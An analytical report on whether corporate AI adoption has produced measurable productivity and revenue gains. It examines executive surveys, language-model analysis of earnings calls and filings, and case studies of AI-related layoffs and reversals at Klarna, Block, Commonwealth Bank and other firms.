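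McKinsey's survey gives some support to the sceptical reading. In 2026, 80% of respondents who used AI at work said that it had improved their own productivity, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it. The second figure had barely changed in a year, although the share of organisations using AI at scale had risen from 38% to 44%. If revenue were only delayed, some of it should have appeared by now. However, the cost of software could hide new revenue in the profit figures, because firms expanding their use of AI pay for the software first. A yes-or-no question about profit would also miss growth at firms that had already said yes.

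The gains may also be real but never appear in revenue. When every firm in an industry can write reports or answer customers more cheaply, competition may push prices down until customers receive most of the benefit. Output per worker would then rise, as executives perceive, while revenue per worker stayed the same.

Asking CFOs the same questions at the end of 2026 would help show whether revenue gains from AI are delayed or executives are too optimistic. If the gains are delayed, the implied gain for 2026 should be around 1.8%, as executives forecast, and firms that started paying for AI early should report it first. If executives are too optimistic, the implied gain should be closer to 2025's 0.6%, and they should forecast another large improvement for 2027. McKinsey's respondents showed a similar pattern in their forecasts of job cuts.

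However, the average gap could stay at 1.2 points even if every firm's revenue arrived on schedule. About 59% of the firms had invested in AI in 2025 and 85% expected to in 2026, and the new investors would have to wait for their revenue too. The researchers would need to follow the 2025 investors separately. They would also need more than executives' estimates, because an optimist can credit AI with sales that would have happened anyway. A better test would compare recorded revenue growth at early investors with that of similar firms that waited.

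A repeat survey would have to separate AI's small expected effect on jobs from much larger changes in employment. According to the Richmond Fed's *CFOs Concerned About Inflation, Cost Pressures* (2026), finance chiefs raised their average forecast of employment growth for 2026 from 2.2% to 3.6% between the first and second quarters. That revision is more than three times the entire loss they had attributed to AI for the year. More firms were also laying people off in the second quarter, and 57% of those cutting staff or leaving posts empty gave uncertain demand as a reason. If a firm's headcount falls by 1% in 2026 only because it lost customers, its forecast about AI could therefore still appear correct.

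## What do earnings calls and company filings say about AI in use?

The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that about 95% of the sentences linking AI to productivity in American earnings calls were about future gains. Karasan's *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) found that passages about AI in companies' written reports became 6.3 times as common after 2022, while passages describing AI in current use became 3.3 times as common. Unlike survey answers, these statements are public and carry a company's name, so researchers can compare them with what the company did next.

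### How researchers turn transcripts into data

An earnings call often has more than 10,000 words, and some studies cover hundreds of thousands of calls. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) explains that running all of that text through a large language model would be too expensive and bring in many irrelevant passages, so researchers narrow it down first.

Researchers start with a keyword search, using a program to pick out every sentence containing a term such as "machine learning" or "ChatGPT". Some write the list of terms by hand. Others start with a few terms and expand the list using word embeddings, which identify words used in similar contexts. The program also saves the sentences just before and after each match, because "it has cut waiting times by a fifth" means little without the sentence that names the system.

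A language model then reads each short passage and answers fixed questions, such as whether the company itself uses AI and whether that use has already begun. People label a sample of passages by hand, and the researchers check how often the model's answers match those labels.

Keyword searches alone can badly mismeasure companies' AI use. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of American banks, counts a bank as having adopted generative AI if its quarterly filing contains a single term from a list that includes "digital transformation" and "algorithmic trading", so a bank could qualify without using any generative AI. *What Corporate AI Text Measures* (2026) checked keyword matches in American companies' disclosures against human labels and found that only 49% were substantiated claims about the company's own AI. With a full set of classification rules, the figure rose to 94%. In the early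 years, most false matches were unrelated acronyms, while later ones mainly concerned other organisations' AI.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as use. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) grades statements in annual reports and ranks a plan to deploy a system one level below a statement that the system is running. It gives "We use Microsoft Copilot" a middling grade because the statement doesn't explain what Copilot does for the company. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) scores annual reports from 1, for general remarks about AI, to 5, for companies with AI at the core of their strategy and financial performance. Meta scores 5 partly because its products use AI, so a high score can reflect what a company sells as well as how its staff work.

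### Talk about the future on earnings calls

The St. Louis Fed economists analysed about 490,000 transcripts from 5,198 listed American companies, covering 2000 to 2025. They searched for words related to productivity, such as "efficiency", and used a small language model, Qwen3-3B, to judge whether each passage also involved AI and whether the speaker was talking about the past, the present or the future. They found 910,955 sentences about productivity. According to IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls*, 1.5% of such sentences mentioned AI in the last quarter of 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 15.6% did three years later.

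Executives use earnings calls largely to discuss the future. About 95% of the sentences about AI and productivity were about the future, but so were roughly 75% of the productivity sentences that did not mention AI. Executives were therefore about one-fifth as likely to describe the past or present when the subject was AI (about 5% of sentences, compared with 25%).

Some of this difference is normal for a new technology. The study doesn't compare these results with what executives said about, for example, cloud computing in its early years, which would help show whether AI is unusual. It found the same pattern in 2023 and 2025, so the balance had not visibly shifted towards realised gains. However, if 5% of AI sentences concerned the past or present in both years, the *number* of such sentences must have grown as executives talked more about AI. They could have been reporting many more actual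 gains even though the percentage stayed the same.

The study reports no human check of the model's answers, and it can be hard to judge whether a statement is about the present or the future. An executive who says that AI is making engineers faster and should raise margins next year is talking about both. The number of transcripts also seems high. It averages 94 per company, but a company listed for all 26 years would have held only 104 quarterly calls, and few stay listed that long. The total may include other events or several versions of the same transcript, which would inflate the count but probably wouldn't change the percentages much.

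Executives also choose which projects to mention. About 95% of the AI sentences described productivity as increasing, compared with 75% of the other sentences, and almost none described a decrease. Commonwealth Bank's failed attempt to replace customer service staff shows that AI projects can make things worse, so bad news is probably rare because of what executives prefer to discuss.

### What companies write in their filings

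Listed American companies must file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator. Karasan found 26,279 passages about AI in 33,064 filings made between 2017 and 2025 by companies that had belonged to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

A passage counted as *operational disclosure* only if it identified the company or one of its units as the user, named an AI technology, stated what the technology was for, and made clear that it was already in use. For example, a company's statement that it uses machine learning to route customer requests would count, but a statement that it plans to build such a system would not.

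| Per 100 filings | 2017–2022 | 2023–2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI passages | 29.31 | 185.38 | 156.07 |
| Passages describing current use | 7.55 | 24.94 | 17.39 |
| Other AI passages | 21.76 | 160.44 | 138.68 |
| Share describing current use | 25.76% | 13.45% | – |

Of the 156.07 additional AI passages per 100 filings, 138.68 (about 89%) did not describe current use. Before 2023, 74% of AI passages already did not describe current use, so 74% of the growth would have been of this kind even if companies had kept the same mix.

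Karasan distinguishes two ways in which the share of AI talk describing current use could fall. In *displacement*, other talk about AI replaces reports of use, so the number of reports falls. In *dilution*, companies report more use than before, but other talk grows even faster. The filings show dilution. Reports of use more than tripled while their share fell, so someone who saw only the share could wrongly conclude that companies had stopped using AI and started talking about it.

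Little of the additional material in filings concerned plans, unlike the talk on earnings calls. Passages describing planned use made up 7% of the total in the earlier period and 6% in the later one, and pilots were rare in both. The growth was in general or unclear passages, which rose from 66% to 81% of the total. These include risk warnings, remarks about the market, and descriptions of AI used by customers or competitors. Companies must describe their risks in filings, which probably explains part of the increase.

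In 2023, around the arrival of ChatGPT, AI passages rose from 44 to 71 per 100 filings. Passages describing current use stayed just under 9 per 100 filings, so their share of AI passages fell. These passages then rose to 25 in 2024 and 39 in 2025, more than four times the 2023 figure. They have made up between 12% and 14% of AI passages each year since 2023.

These numbers depend heavily on a human audit, in which an annotator labelled 1,000 passages so that Karasan could correct the language model's totals. The model found only about 57% of the reports of current use, and about 19% of the passages it labelled as current use were something else. The correction removed an estimated 590 passages from the model's 3,049 and added 1,886 that it had missed, giving 4,345.

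One annotator's judgment therefore largely determines the result. No second person labelled the same passages independently, so we don't know how often another careful reader would have disagreed. An AI-assisted review also changed labels on 68 of the first 200 passages, although some changes may have concerned details other than current use. Karasan then used the 1,000 passages to improve the model's instructions, so the model would probably score lower on new text than reported. The shares for the two periods come from the human labels alone, so this reuse doesn't bias them, but the yearly figures also depend on the model and are less reliable.

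The 95% confidence interval for the fall in the share is 6 to 19 percentage points, which covers only sampling error. The exact size of the fall is uncertain, but it is fairly clear that the share fell, since the uncorrected model also shows it falling by about half.

### Does talk about AI predict investment?

At first, companies that talked more about AI didn't seem to go on to spend or hire more, though we would expect them to if they meant what they said. The number of sentences mentioning AI on earnings calls increased more than fivefold after ChatGPT's release, according to the San Francisco Fed, but the St. Louis Fed's *AI Hype or Reality?* (2024) found no similar rise in capital or research spending.

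Kalyani and Li (2026), in *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, identified "AI-positive" companies by counting positive and negative words in executives' sentences about AI. In the first three quarters of 2025, these companies' investment grew about 25 percentage points faster than that of other companies. But the largest ones accounted for nearly all of the group's contribution to investment growth, while many smaller ones hardly raised their investment. Most of the large companies' contribution came from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which were largely building data centres to meet demand for AI. Their spending is therefore better evidence of the demand they expect than of what AI has done for their own productivity.

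Boyuan Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, tested whether companies that talk about AI also hire for it. Li used earnings calls and employees' résumés from 721 American companies outside the technology industry between 2016 and 2024 to measure how much executives talked about AI that their companies were developing themselves, and what share of their staff held AI-related positions. Companies that talked more about AI later employed more AI staff. But when Li compared each company with itself over time, an increase in talk did not predict an increase in AI staff during the next two years. Large, well-funded companies tend to do more of both, which can explain why the first comparison shows a link and the second doesn't.

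Before 2019, talk about AI did predict hiring of AI specialists within the same company. Executives' statements about AI may have become less informative as the subject became fashionable. But Li's test suits companies that build their own AI. Li deliberately excluded talk about outsourced AI, and a company can now buy an AI agent and use it without hiring any AI specialists. The lack of a link between talk and hiring is therefore weak evidence about AI use at companies that buy it ready-made.

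*Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (Wen and Guo, 2026) found a similar result among about 2,300 companies listed in mainland China. The study measured talk by how often AI terms appeared in company documents, and gave it more weight when a model that reads text and images classified a company's slides as not supporting its claims. Within the same company, more talk did not predict more investment over the following year. At companies that had trouble raising money, it predicted slightly less.

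However, none of the three parts of Wen and Guo's investment index is specific to AI. The index combines the share of invention patents among a company's new patents, its spending on software and other intangible assets, and the share of pay that goes to research staff. A manufacturer could raise its score with battery patents, or use AI services heavily without raising it. Stronger evidence is that the companies that talked a lot about AI but scored low on investment had also been unusually enthusiastic about blockchain and the metaverse between 2017 and 2021, and Wen and Guo found no sign that related business followed.

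Investors in China at first rewarded companies for talking about AI. Companies whose AI talk was one standard deviation higher had share returns about 1.3% higher in the days around an earnings announcement. Over 180 days, talk alone made no clear difference to returns. But among companies with high talk and low investment, each additional standard deviation of talk went with returns about 7 percentage points lower. Wen and Guo identified these companies partly by their investment over the following four quarters, which investors could not yet have known. A company whose business is failing will invest less and lose value whether or not it exaggerated its AI, so investors weren't necessarily punishing exaggeration.

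American share prices followed a similar path. In Li's later poster, also titled *AI Washing*, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI talk was associated with a gain of 0.2% over three days, but a loss of 1.9% within a year. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI staff was associated with a gain of 9.3% over twelve months. The poster measures talk by statements about future plans, while the earlier paper used statements about current investment, so their results aren't directly comparable.

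### Linking reported deployment to company results

Rice and Guerrini (2026), economists at two European central banks, studied what happens to companies after they start reporting AI use. In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, they used earnings calls and accounts from 13,331 listed companies worldwide between 2010 and 2025. They counted a company as a sustained adopter once its calls described AI deployment in two consecutive quarters, and matched 1,296 adopters with similar companies in the same sector that had never reported deploying AI.

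Before ChatGPT's release, adopters' revenue grew about 1.75 percentage points a year more slowly than that of matched companies, with no clear difference in employment. From late 2022, adopters' employment grew about 0.7 points a year more slowly and their revenue per employee about 1.6 points faster, although the revenue result was only marginally significant. Rice and Guerrini interpret this as a sign that generative AI has begun to replace labour.

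Those figures come from slides that Rice and Guerrini presented in June. Their March working paper reports a larger slowdown in employment growth, 1.7 points, for companies that adopted AI from 2023 onwards. The two estimates measure slightly different things because the slides divide the results by the date of the outcome, while the paper divides companies by when they first reported AI. In the paper, a single quarter of reported AI is enough to count a company as an adopter.

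Their definition of deployment is also broad and includes pilots, investment in AI, and plans due to take effect within three months. Max Financial Services, an Indian insurance group, qualified by piloting a chatbot for its customer service team. Of the passages the language model classified, it marked 58% as deployment under this definition, whereas only 13% of recent AI passages met Karasan's stricter test. Executives may speak more freely on calls than in filings, but the difference in definitions must account for some of this gap.

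Small errors can also add up, because a single positive sentence is enough to mark a whole quarter as positive. On 500 human-labelled sentences, the model was right about 87% of the time, but the accuracy figures imply that it wrongly accepted about one in five of the sentences that did not describe deployment. Calls with any AI keywords averaged about five flagged sentences. If the errors were independent, a call with five flagged sentences, none of which described deployment, would have a 67% chance of counting as positive (1 − 0.8⁵). The true chance is probably lower, because the model tends to judge similar sentences alike. Requiring two consecutive positive quarters also removes some false adopters.

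Such errors would normally make a real effect look smaller. When Rice and Guerrini kept only the model's most confident classifications, the estimated slowdown in employment growth over the whole period nearly doubled, from 1.4 to 2.7 points. That result would be hard to explain if the statements about AI were just noise.

Restructuring in anticipation of AI would produce the same pattern, which is a harder problem. Suppose one company freezes hiring because AI is already doing the work, and another because its managers expect AI to do it next year. If both have launched pilots and discussed them on two consecutive calls, they look identical in this data. Rice and Guerrini acknowledge that companies may have had restructuring plans that the data doesn't show, and that interest rates rose during the same period. Faster growth in revenue per employee doesn't distinguish the two cases either,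 because cutting staff raises that figure immediately if sales hold up for a while.

### What text can measure

Earnings calls and company filings are a good measure of attention to AI. Even fairly crude counts of AI terms show the increase, and Karasan's results barely changed when the search excluded newer terms such as "generative AI" and "large language model."

Measuring AI use takes much more careful coding than searching for keywords. In *What Corporate AI Text Measures*, the share of companies that mentioned an AI keyword was typically about 21 percentage points higher than the share that made a substantiated claim about their own AI. Weaker claims also did not reliably come before substantiated ones, since 77% of the companies that made a substantiated claim had made no weaker claim first. Silence is just as hard to interpret, because companies may use AI that they consider too routine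 or too commercially sensitive to mention.

Company filings and earnings calls reveal very little about AI capability. A company that uses machine learning to route customer requests meets all four of Karasan's conditions whether the system routes 60% or 99% of them correctly. The company could have described the system in the same words in 2019 and 2025, even if it had switched to a far better one in between. To judge capability from a figure like Salesforce's, that AI agents handle about half of customer interactions, an outsider would need to know how the company defines "handle" and how many of those customers had to come back with the same problem.

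## What happened at companies that restructured early?

Commonwealth Bank of Australia cancelled its AI-related job cuts within weeks of announcing them in 2025. Klarna, the Swedish payments company, started recruiting human customer service agents again the same year, although its chatbot later took over more work. Block, the American company behind Square and Cash App, cut more than 4,000 jobs in February 2026. It has since reported higher profits, and it began another round of cuts in November.

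### Klarna and the harder cases

In February 2024, Klarna announced the first month's results for its customer service assistant, which ran on OpenAI's models. Klarna said the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents, an estimate of workload rather than the number of people dismissed. Klarna had results from actual use, but a count of conversations shows little about how well the assistant handled difficult ones.

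In December 2024 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that AI could already do all the jobs that people do. By then Klarna had largely stopped hiring, and its workforce had fallen from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400, mostly because it didn't replace people who left.

The chatbot accounts for only part of that fall. Klarna had already laid off about a tenth of its staff in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and it was preparing to list its shares, which gave it another reason to keep costs down. Many of its customer service agents worked for outside contractors, so they were never counted in its headcount.

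In 2025 Klarna began recruiting human agents again. Siemiatkowski acknowledged that the company had relied too heavily on a chatbot to cut costs (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*). Klarna kept the chatbot, and in November 2025 it estimated that the chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents, up from 700. A year later, a spokesperson said the company needed people "for complex, sensitive cases" and had directly hired a "small number" of them (Hong, 2026, *‘AI rebounding’*). Klarna seems to have been roughly right that the chatbot could handle routine enquiries, but wrong to rely on it for the rest.

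### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

Commonwealth Bank had much less evidence. When it announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, it said that a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Even if that was true, it wouldn't have justified the cut. Forty-five people on a 38-hour week work a total of 1,710 hours, so the 2,000 calls would have filled their time only if each took about 50 minutes. At a more typical 10 minutes per call, the bot would have saved the work of about nine people. The bank must have expected the bot to take many more calls later, or had other reasons for wanting a smaller team.

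The staff's union disputed the figure, and in August the bank admitted that the jobs had not been redundant. Simple arithmetic could have caught this staffing mistake, so the episode is weak evidence about how good the voice bot was.

### Salesforce's 4,000 jobs

Salesforce justified cutting about 4,000 of its 9,000 support jobs (44%) by pointing to work that AI was already doing. AI agents handle about half of its customer interactions, which at first sight fits the size of the cut well.

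AI's share of the interactions matches the share of jobs removed less closely if the interactions differ in length. Customers probably bring the AI agents more password resets than broken integrations. Suppose the conversations that people handle take twice as long, on average, as the ones AI handles. AI's half of the interactions would then be only a third of the work, equivalent to 3,000 of the original 9,000 jobs, and would not explain the other 1,000 jobs removed. The remaining staff might work faster with AI's help, or customers might wait longer. Customers may also ask more questions because an agent answers at once, in which case some of what AI handles is work that nobody did before.

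Salesforce's claim is therefore evidence that AI does a large part of its support work, but not that AI does the work of 4,000 people. It is still much better evidence than Commonwealth Bank had, because Salesforce has run the system at this scale and described what share of the work the system does.

### Why Block cut 40% of its staff

Block could show a clear gain in one department, engineering. *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026) reports that the company's engineers had used goose, an AI agent built in-house, for about 18 months. Amrita Ahuja, then chief financial and operating officer, said a risk model that would once have taken a full quarter to build had taken a fraction of that time. Payment Expert's *AI made us do it* adds that each engineer was shipping over 40% more production code than in September 2025.

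With a 40% gain in code shipped per engineer, 71 engineers can ship about as much as 100 did before. That would make up for a 29% cut in engineering if shipping code were all that engineers did. Block cut over 40% of the whole company, including people who write no code, and gave no comparable figure for their work. The engineering gain had already been realised, but the rest of the cut depended on what Block's leaders expected or on reasons unrelated to AI.

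In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, chief executive Jack Dorsey wrote that a much smaller team could already do more and do it better, and that the tools' capabilities were "compounding faster every week". He predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year and make similar changes. Ahuja told Estrada that the leaders had chosen one bold restructuring, in line with where they believed the world was heading, over a series of smaller cuts. This closely matches anticipatory restructuring, although Block also had some results from AI.

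Dorsey's prediction about other companies looks unlikely to come true by its February 2027 deadline. In McKinsey's mid-2026 survey, only 14% of respondents said AI had reduced their workforce over the previous year.

Ahuja told critics who suspected ordinary overstaffing to "Look at the data". Block had earned about $500,000 in gross profit (revenue minus direct costs) per employee in 2019 and about $1 million in 2025, and would earn about $2 million in 2026 if it met its targets. But most of the last doubling comes from the layoffs. Block forecast that gross profit would grow by 18% in 2026, which would have brought the figure to about $1.2 million with the old workforce. The rest comes from dividing the same profit by 6,000 people instead of 10,000. Any company that cuts staff without losing sales can raise its gross profit per employee this way, with or without AI.

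The day after the announcement, Dorsey conceded that Block had hired too many people during the pandemic because he had "incorrectly built two separate company structures", one for Square and one for Cash App. He said the company had corrected this in 2024, and that blaming overhiring alone ignored its expansion into lending and banking.

Block had been shrinking for two years before it cited AI. It employed 13,000 people in late 2023, then cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*. In early February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that up to 10% of the workforce was at risk in annual performance reviews. If those employees were among the 4,000 who lost their jobs three weeks later, they could make up about a quarter of those layoffs.

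Dorsey has also given another reason, saying that a chain of command had been slowing the flow of information and that he wanted a company with fewer managers, as Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026) reported in December. Companies removed layers of management long before they had AI agents, and Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) described doubts about his explanation within days. Seven employees interviewed by Business Insider did not know how the transformation was supposed to work, according to Josh Bersin's *Is Block’s Decision To Layoff 40% of Its Workforce A Bellwether*. If AI had already taken over much of the work, some of them would probably have noticed, although seven people are a tiny sample and a company can have a plan without explaining it to everyone.

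### Block since the cut

Within weeks, Block rehired about four people, or about 0.1% of those who left. One said the company had called his layoff a clerical error (Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026)). Richard Hesse, a technical lead, argued that the cuts had left critical work understaffed, and leaders then agreed to bring back some of his teammates, though not to restore the team's former size (Particle.news' *Block Rehires At Least Four Workers After 4,000 Layoffs*). The rehires show that Block made some mistakes in choosing whom to dismiss, which would be hard to avoid in a cut of that size.

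The best evidence that AI was doing more of the work came in May, when Dorsey reported in Block's *Form 8-K* (2026) that production code changes per engineer had risen to more than 2.5 times their January level by mid-April. A tool called Builderbot was making 15% of production changes almost by itself, with a person deciding only whether to release them.

Cutting engineers would raise the number of changes per engineer even if nothing else improved, but probably not by this much. If Block cut engineers in the same proportion as other staff, about 60% of them remained, and 2.5 times as many changes from each would make the total about 1.5 times as large as before. The total would have stayed flat only if Block had dismissed 60% of its engineers. However, a change can be anything from one line to a new product, and AI agents make it easy to produce many small ones.

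Quality apparently improved as well. The rate of incidents after a code change was over 70% lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Smaller changes tend to cause fewer incidents each, so part of the improvement may come from engineers splitting their work into smaller pieces. Block also credited a broader effort to make its systems reliable. Most of the quarter had passed before the layoffs, so the figure is better evidence about the tools than about whether 6,000 people can run the company safely.

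Block's financial results before and after the cut are below. Adjusted operating income excludes restructuring costs, among other items. The figure for the second quarter of 2026 is calculated by increasing the year-earlier amount by 57%, the growth reported in SiliconANGLE's *Block shares slip despite second-quarter beat and raised 2026 guidance* (2026).

| Quarter | Gross profit | Growth on a year earlier | Adjusted operating income |
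|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $2.29bn | 9% | $466m |
| Q2 2025 | $2.54bn | 14% | $550m |
| Q3 2025 | $2.66bn | 18% | $480m |
| Q4 2025 | $2.87bn | 24% | $588m |
| Q1 2026 | $2.91bn | 27% | $728m |
| Q2 2026 | $3.17bn | 25% | about $860m |
| Q3 2026 | $3.24bn | 22% | $923m |

Gross profit growth accelerated throughout 2025 and has slowed a little since early 2026, so the layoffs did not start the boom. Much of the growth came from lending. Cash App's short-term consumer loans, called Borrow, grew by 175% in the first quarter of 2026.

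Gross profit also leaves out losses on bad loans. Shaju and Srivastava (2026) reported in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* that Block's losses on loans and other receivables rose 65.6% to $601.7 million in the third quarter. The increase of about $240 million from a year earlier equals roughly 40% of the increase in gross profit. The higher losses don't necessarily mean that a smaller staff was lending carelessly, because lending had grown even faster earlier in the year.

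These figures give a rough estimate of how much the cut contributed. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, adjusted operating income rose by $443 million. Gross profit rose by about $580 million and loan losses by about $240 million, so lower costs of every other kind contributed about $100 million. Product development alone cost 11% less than a year earlier, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026). Block projects that the restructuring will save $800 million to $900 million a year, or $200 million to $225 million a quarter. If it is already saving that much, it has spent about half of the savings on other things. At a net saving of about $100 million a quarter, the company would need about 15 months to recover the $495 million cost of the restructuring.

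The article in 商傳媒 infers from these results that AI and automation are filling the gap left by the departed workers. That may be true, but a company that had employed thousands of people it didn't need would report much the same numbers, because dismissing them would cut costs immediately without customers noticing. The results do count against the view that Block badly damaged itself. It now forecasts a gross profit of $12.63 billion for 2026, up from the $12.20 billion it forecast when it announced the layoffs.

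On 4 November, a day after its third-quarter results, Block told more employees that it was eliminating their jobs. Baller Alert, citing Business Insider, says the cuts affected customer operations, risk operations, and the teams that produce training and content. In its internal message, Block mentioned "better tools to handle routine tasks" but not AI specifically, and it has not said how many people are leaving. In February, Dorsey had defended a single large cut by arguing that repeated rounds would destroy morale and trust. The new round could mean that AI has improved faster than he expected, or that he misjudged how many people the company needed. Block also now has more reason to present itself as an AI success, because it began selling its internal tools to other businesses this autumn and expects its first revenue from them in the fourth quarter.

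### Qantas and the move to India

The Australian airline Qantas is cutting 850 jobs in what it describes as an AI-driven overhaul with the consulting firm Accenture. *The AI layoff question* (Duneja, 2026) reports that Qantas plans to transfer some corporate functions to Accenture, mainly in India, and then transform them with AI and automation. Qantas has not identified any AI system that already does this work.

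Uri Gal, a professor at the University of Sydney Business School, asked why the work first has to go to other employees if AI is making the jobs redundant. Accenture may know how to automate the work and need people to do it in the meantime. Even so, the first savings would come from lower wages in India, and AI would contribute only later, if the plan succeeds. The Australian Services Union, which represents the affected staff, accused the airline of "using AI to launder their cuts".

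Qantas said it was consulting unions and looking for other jobs for the people affected, but did not respond to the accusation of AI washing. It is too early to judge the results, but the number of people Accenture employs on the Qantas contract in a year or two will be a useful sign. If it is still near 850, Qantas will have moved the jobs to Accenture and automated little of the work.

### Ford's engineers were not a reversal

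In June 2026 Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control performed worse than it expected. News stories often include Ford among companies that regret replacing people with AI, but the accounts by Bussewitz and Hong don't show a *reversal*, which means restoring jobs or human work that a company removed because of AI. Neither writer reports that Ford had laid these engineers off because of AI, and the ones it promoted already worked there.

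Ford's case is better evidence of relying too much on automated checks. Ford expected the tools to catch defects that, it turned out, only people with decades of design experience could catch. It credits the tools with part of its improvement in quality and has kept them, so the engineers now work alongside the AI.

### What surveys of regret and rehiring measure

SHL, which sells tests for assessing employees and job applicants, surveyed workers in the United States and Britain in June and July 2026. In the American group, 19.1% said that their employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them to return. That figure is a share of all American respondents, including people who never lost a job, but the headline of Hong's article presents it as the share of workers replaced by AI who are being asked back. Hong gives no sample size.

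SHL's 19.1% figure is far too high if taken literally. About 160 million people work in the United States, and 19.1% of them would be about 30 million. American employers have attributed about 214,000 job cuts to AI since 2023, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Even if that count included only one in ten AI-related cuts, the real total would be about 2 million. Either SHL's respondents were very unusual, or many of them counted something milder, such as a chatbot taking over a task that a manager later gave back to an employee. SHL also benefits if employers believe they should assess their staff's abilities before automating jobs.

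In a July 2026 survey by the staffing company Robert Half, 32% of American hiring managers whose organisations had eliminated positions because of AI said they later had to reinstate the same or similar roles. Robert Half earns money when companies hire, so it has an interest in this finding. Asked why they reinstated roles, 40% of managers said the jobs needed institutional knowledge that AI couldn't replace, and 39% mentioned increased business demand. Reinstating roles to meet higher demand doesn't necessarily mean that the AI failed.

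Forrester, a research and advisory firm, reports that 55% of employers regret laying off workers for AI. It also expects companies to quietly reverse half of all AI-attributed layoffs, often by hiring offshore or at much lower wages, according to *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026). The article's title presents that prediction as something already happening. An executive might also regret a layoff because it hurt morale or attracted bad publicity, even if the AI worked well. And Forrester sells advice on technology and the workforce, so it benefits when many employers regret their layoffs.

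### Why there is no failure rate

None of these surveys can show what proportion of AI-related layoffs fail, partly because a yes-or-no question treats very different reversals as the same. Commonwealth Bank restored all 45 jobs, while Block restored about four of more than 4,000. A manager at either company could truthfully tell Robert Half that the company had reinstated roles. To calculate a failure rate, researchers would need to know what fraction of the eliminated jobs each company restored, and whether it did so because the AI couldn't do the work.

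News coverage is no better, because journalists are more likely to report a reversal than a chatbot that keeps working. Suppose 1,000 companies replace staff with AI and 100 of them reverse the decision. If journalists report half of the reversals but only 5% of the 900 successes, they will cover 50 failures and 45 successes. A reader would conclude that more than half of such projects fail, when only 10% do.

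Companies also hide reversals, which biases the count in the other direction, and nobody knows which bias is larger. Lucy Beaumont, a senior vice president at SHL, told the Associated Press that shareholders may have loved the original cut, so executives restore the jobs quietly. Counts of rehiring may also miss work that a company brings back through a contractor or under a new job title.

When a company does reverse a job cut, the cause may be its own lack of preparation. Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, said that organisations spend too little time working out how their processes run and where people add value. Betsy Summers, an analyst at Forrester, made a similar point about work that job descriptions leave out, such as building trust within a team. An AI agent can't follow a procedure that only a departed employee knew. Writing such procedures down before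 layoffs would help, even where a better model might not.

Evidence from these reversals also becomes outdated as AI systems improve. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank both changed course in 2025, when they were using much weaker systems than companies can buy now. A bank that tried a voice agent again in late 2026, and this time counted its calls correctly, could get a different result.

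## Why would a company act before the technology has proved itself?

A company that expects AI to take over a job next year can often save money by leaving the job vacant today. Dismissing someone who already does the job usually loses money, even if the forecast proves right. An example with invented numbers shows why, and how strong any other motive for early layoffs would have to be.

### A vacancy and a dismissal

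Suppose a worker earns 100 a year and adds 112 a year to the company's income beyond what AI already contributes, a surplus of 12. Hiring someone costs 20, and dismissing someone costs 40 in severance. AI takes over the whole job after the first year with probability *p*. If it doesn't, the company will want a person in the job from then on. The table shows what the company gains or loses on the worker over two years.

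| | AI takes over after year one | AI does not take over |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the vacancy now | −20 + 12 − 40 = −48 | −20 + 12 + 12 = 4 |
| Leave it open for a year | 0 | −20 + 12 = −8 |
| **Gain from leaving it open** | **48** | **−12** |
| Keep the current worker for now | 12 − 40 = −28 | 12 + 12 = 24 |
| Dismiss the worker now | −40 | −40 − 20 + 12 = −48 |
| **Gain from dismissing now** | **−12** | **−72** |

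By leaving the vacancy open, the company gives up a surplus of 12 in the first year. If AI then takes over, it has avoided paying 20 to hire someone and 40 to dismiss them. If AI doesn't take over, it has only postponed the hiring cost. The average gain is

*48p − 12(1 − p) = 60p − 12*

which is positive once *p* exceeds 20%. A manager who thinks there is a one-in-four chance that AI will do the job next year should therefore wait, even though AI will probably not be ready.

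For the current worker, the average gain from dismissal is

*−12p − 72(1 − p) = 60p − 72*

which is negative for every possible *p*. Even if AI is certain to take over, the company loses 12. It has to pay the severance sooner or later, so early dismissal saves nothing and costs a year's surplus. If AI doesn't arrive, the company has also paid 40 in severance and must pay 20 to hire a replacement.

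The example assumes that the company refills the job in the second year, even though the new worker's surplus of 12 that year doesn't cover the hiring cost of 20. Refilling it makes sense if the job will last several more years. If the company would leave the job empty for good, leaving a vacancy open is worthwhile once *p* exceeds about 8%, and early dismissal still loses money at any *p*.

An expectation about AI can justify a hiring freeze by itself, but early dismissal needs a further motive worth at least 72 − 60*p* per worker, where *p* is the chance that AI takes over the work. If that chance is 50%, the motive must be worth at least 42, or about five months' pay. At 90%, the minimum falls to 18.

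Overconfidence about what AI can do now could explain early dismissals better than overconfidence about the future, since dismissing a worker early loses money even when the manager is certain of what AI will do later. A manager who wrongly believes that AI already does half the job may think that the worker adds only 50 a year while earning 100. Keeping the worker then seems to lose 50 a year, which is more than the severance. Commonwealth Bank may have made this kind of mistake when it cut 45 jobs because it believed its voice bot was already reducing calls to staff.

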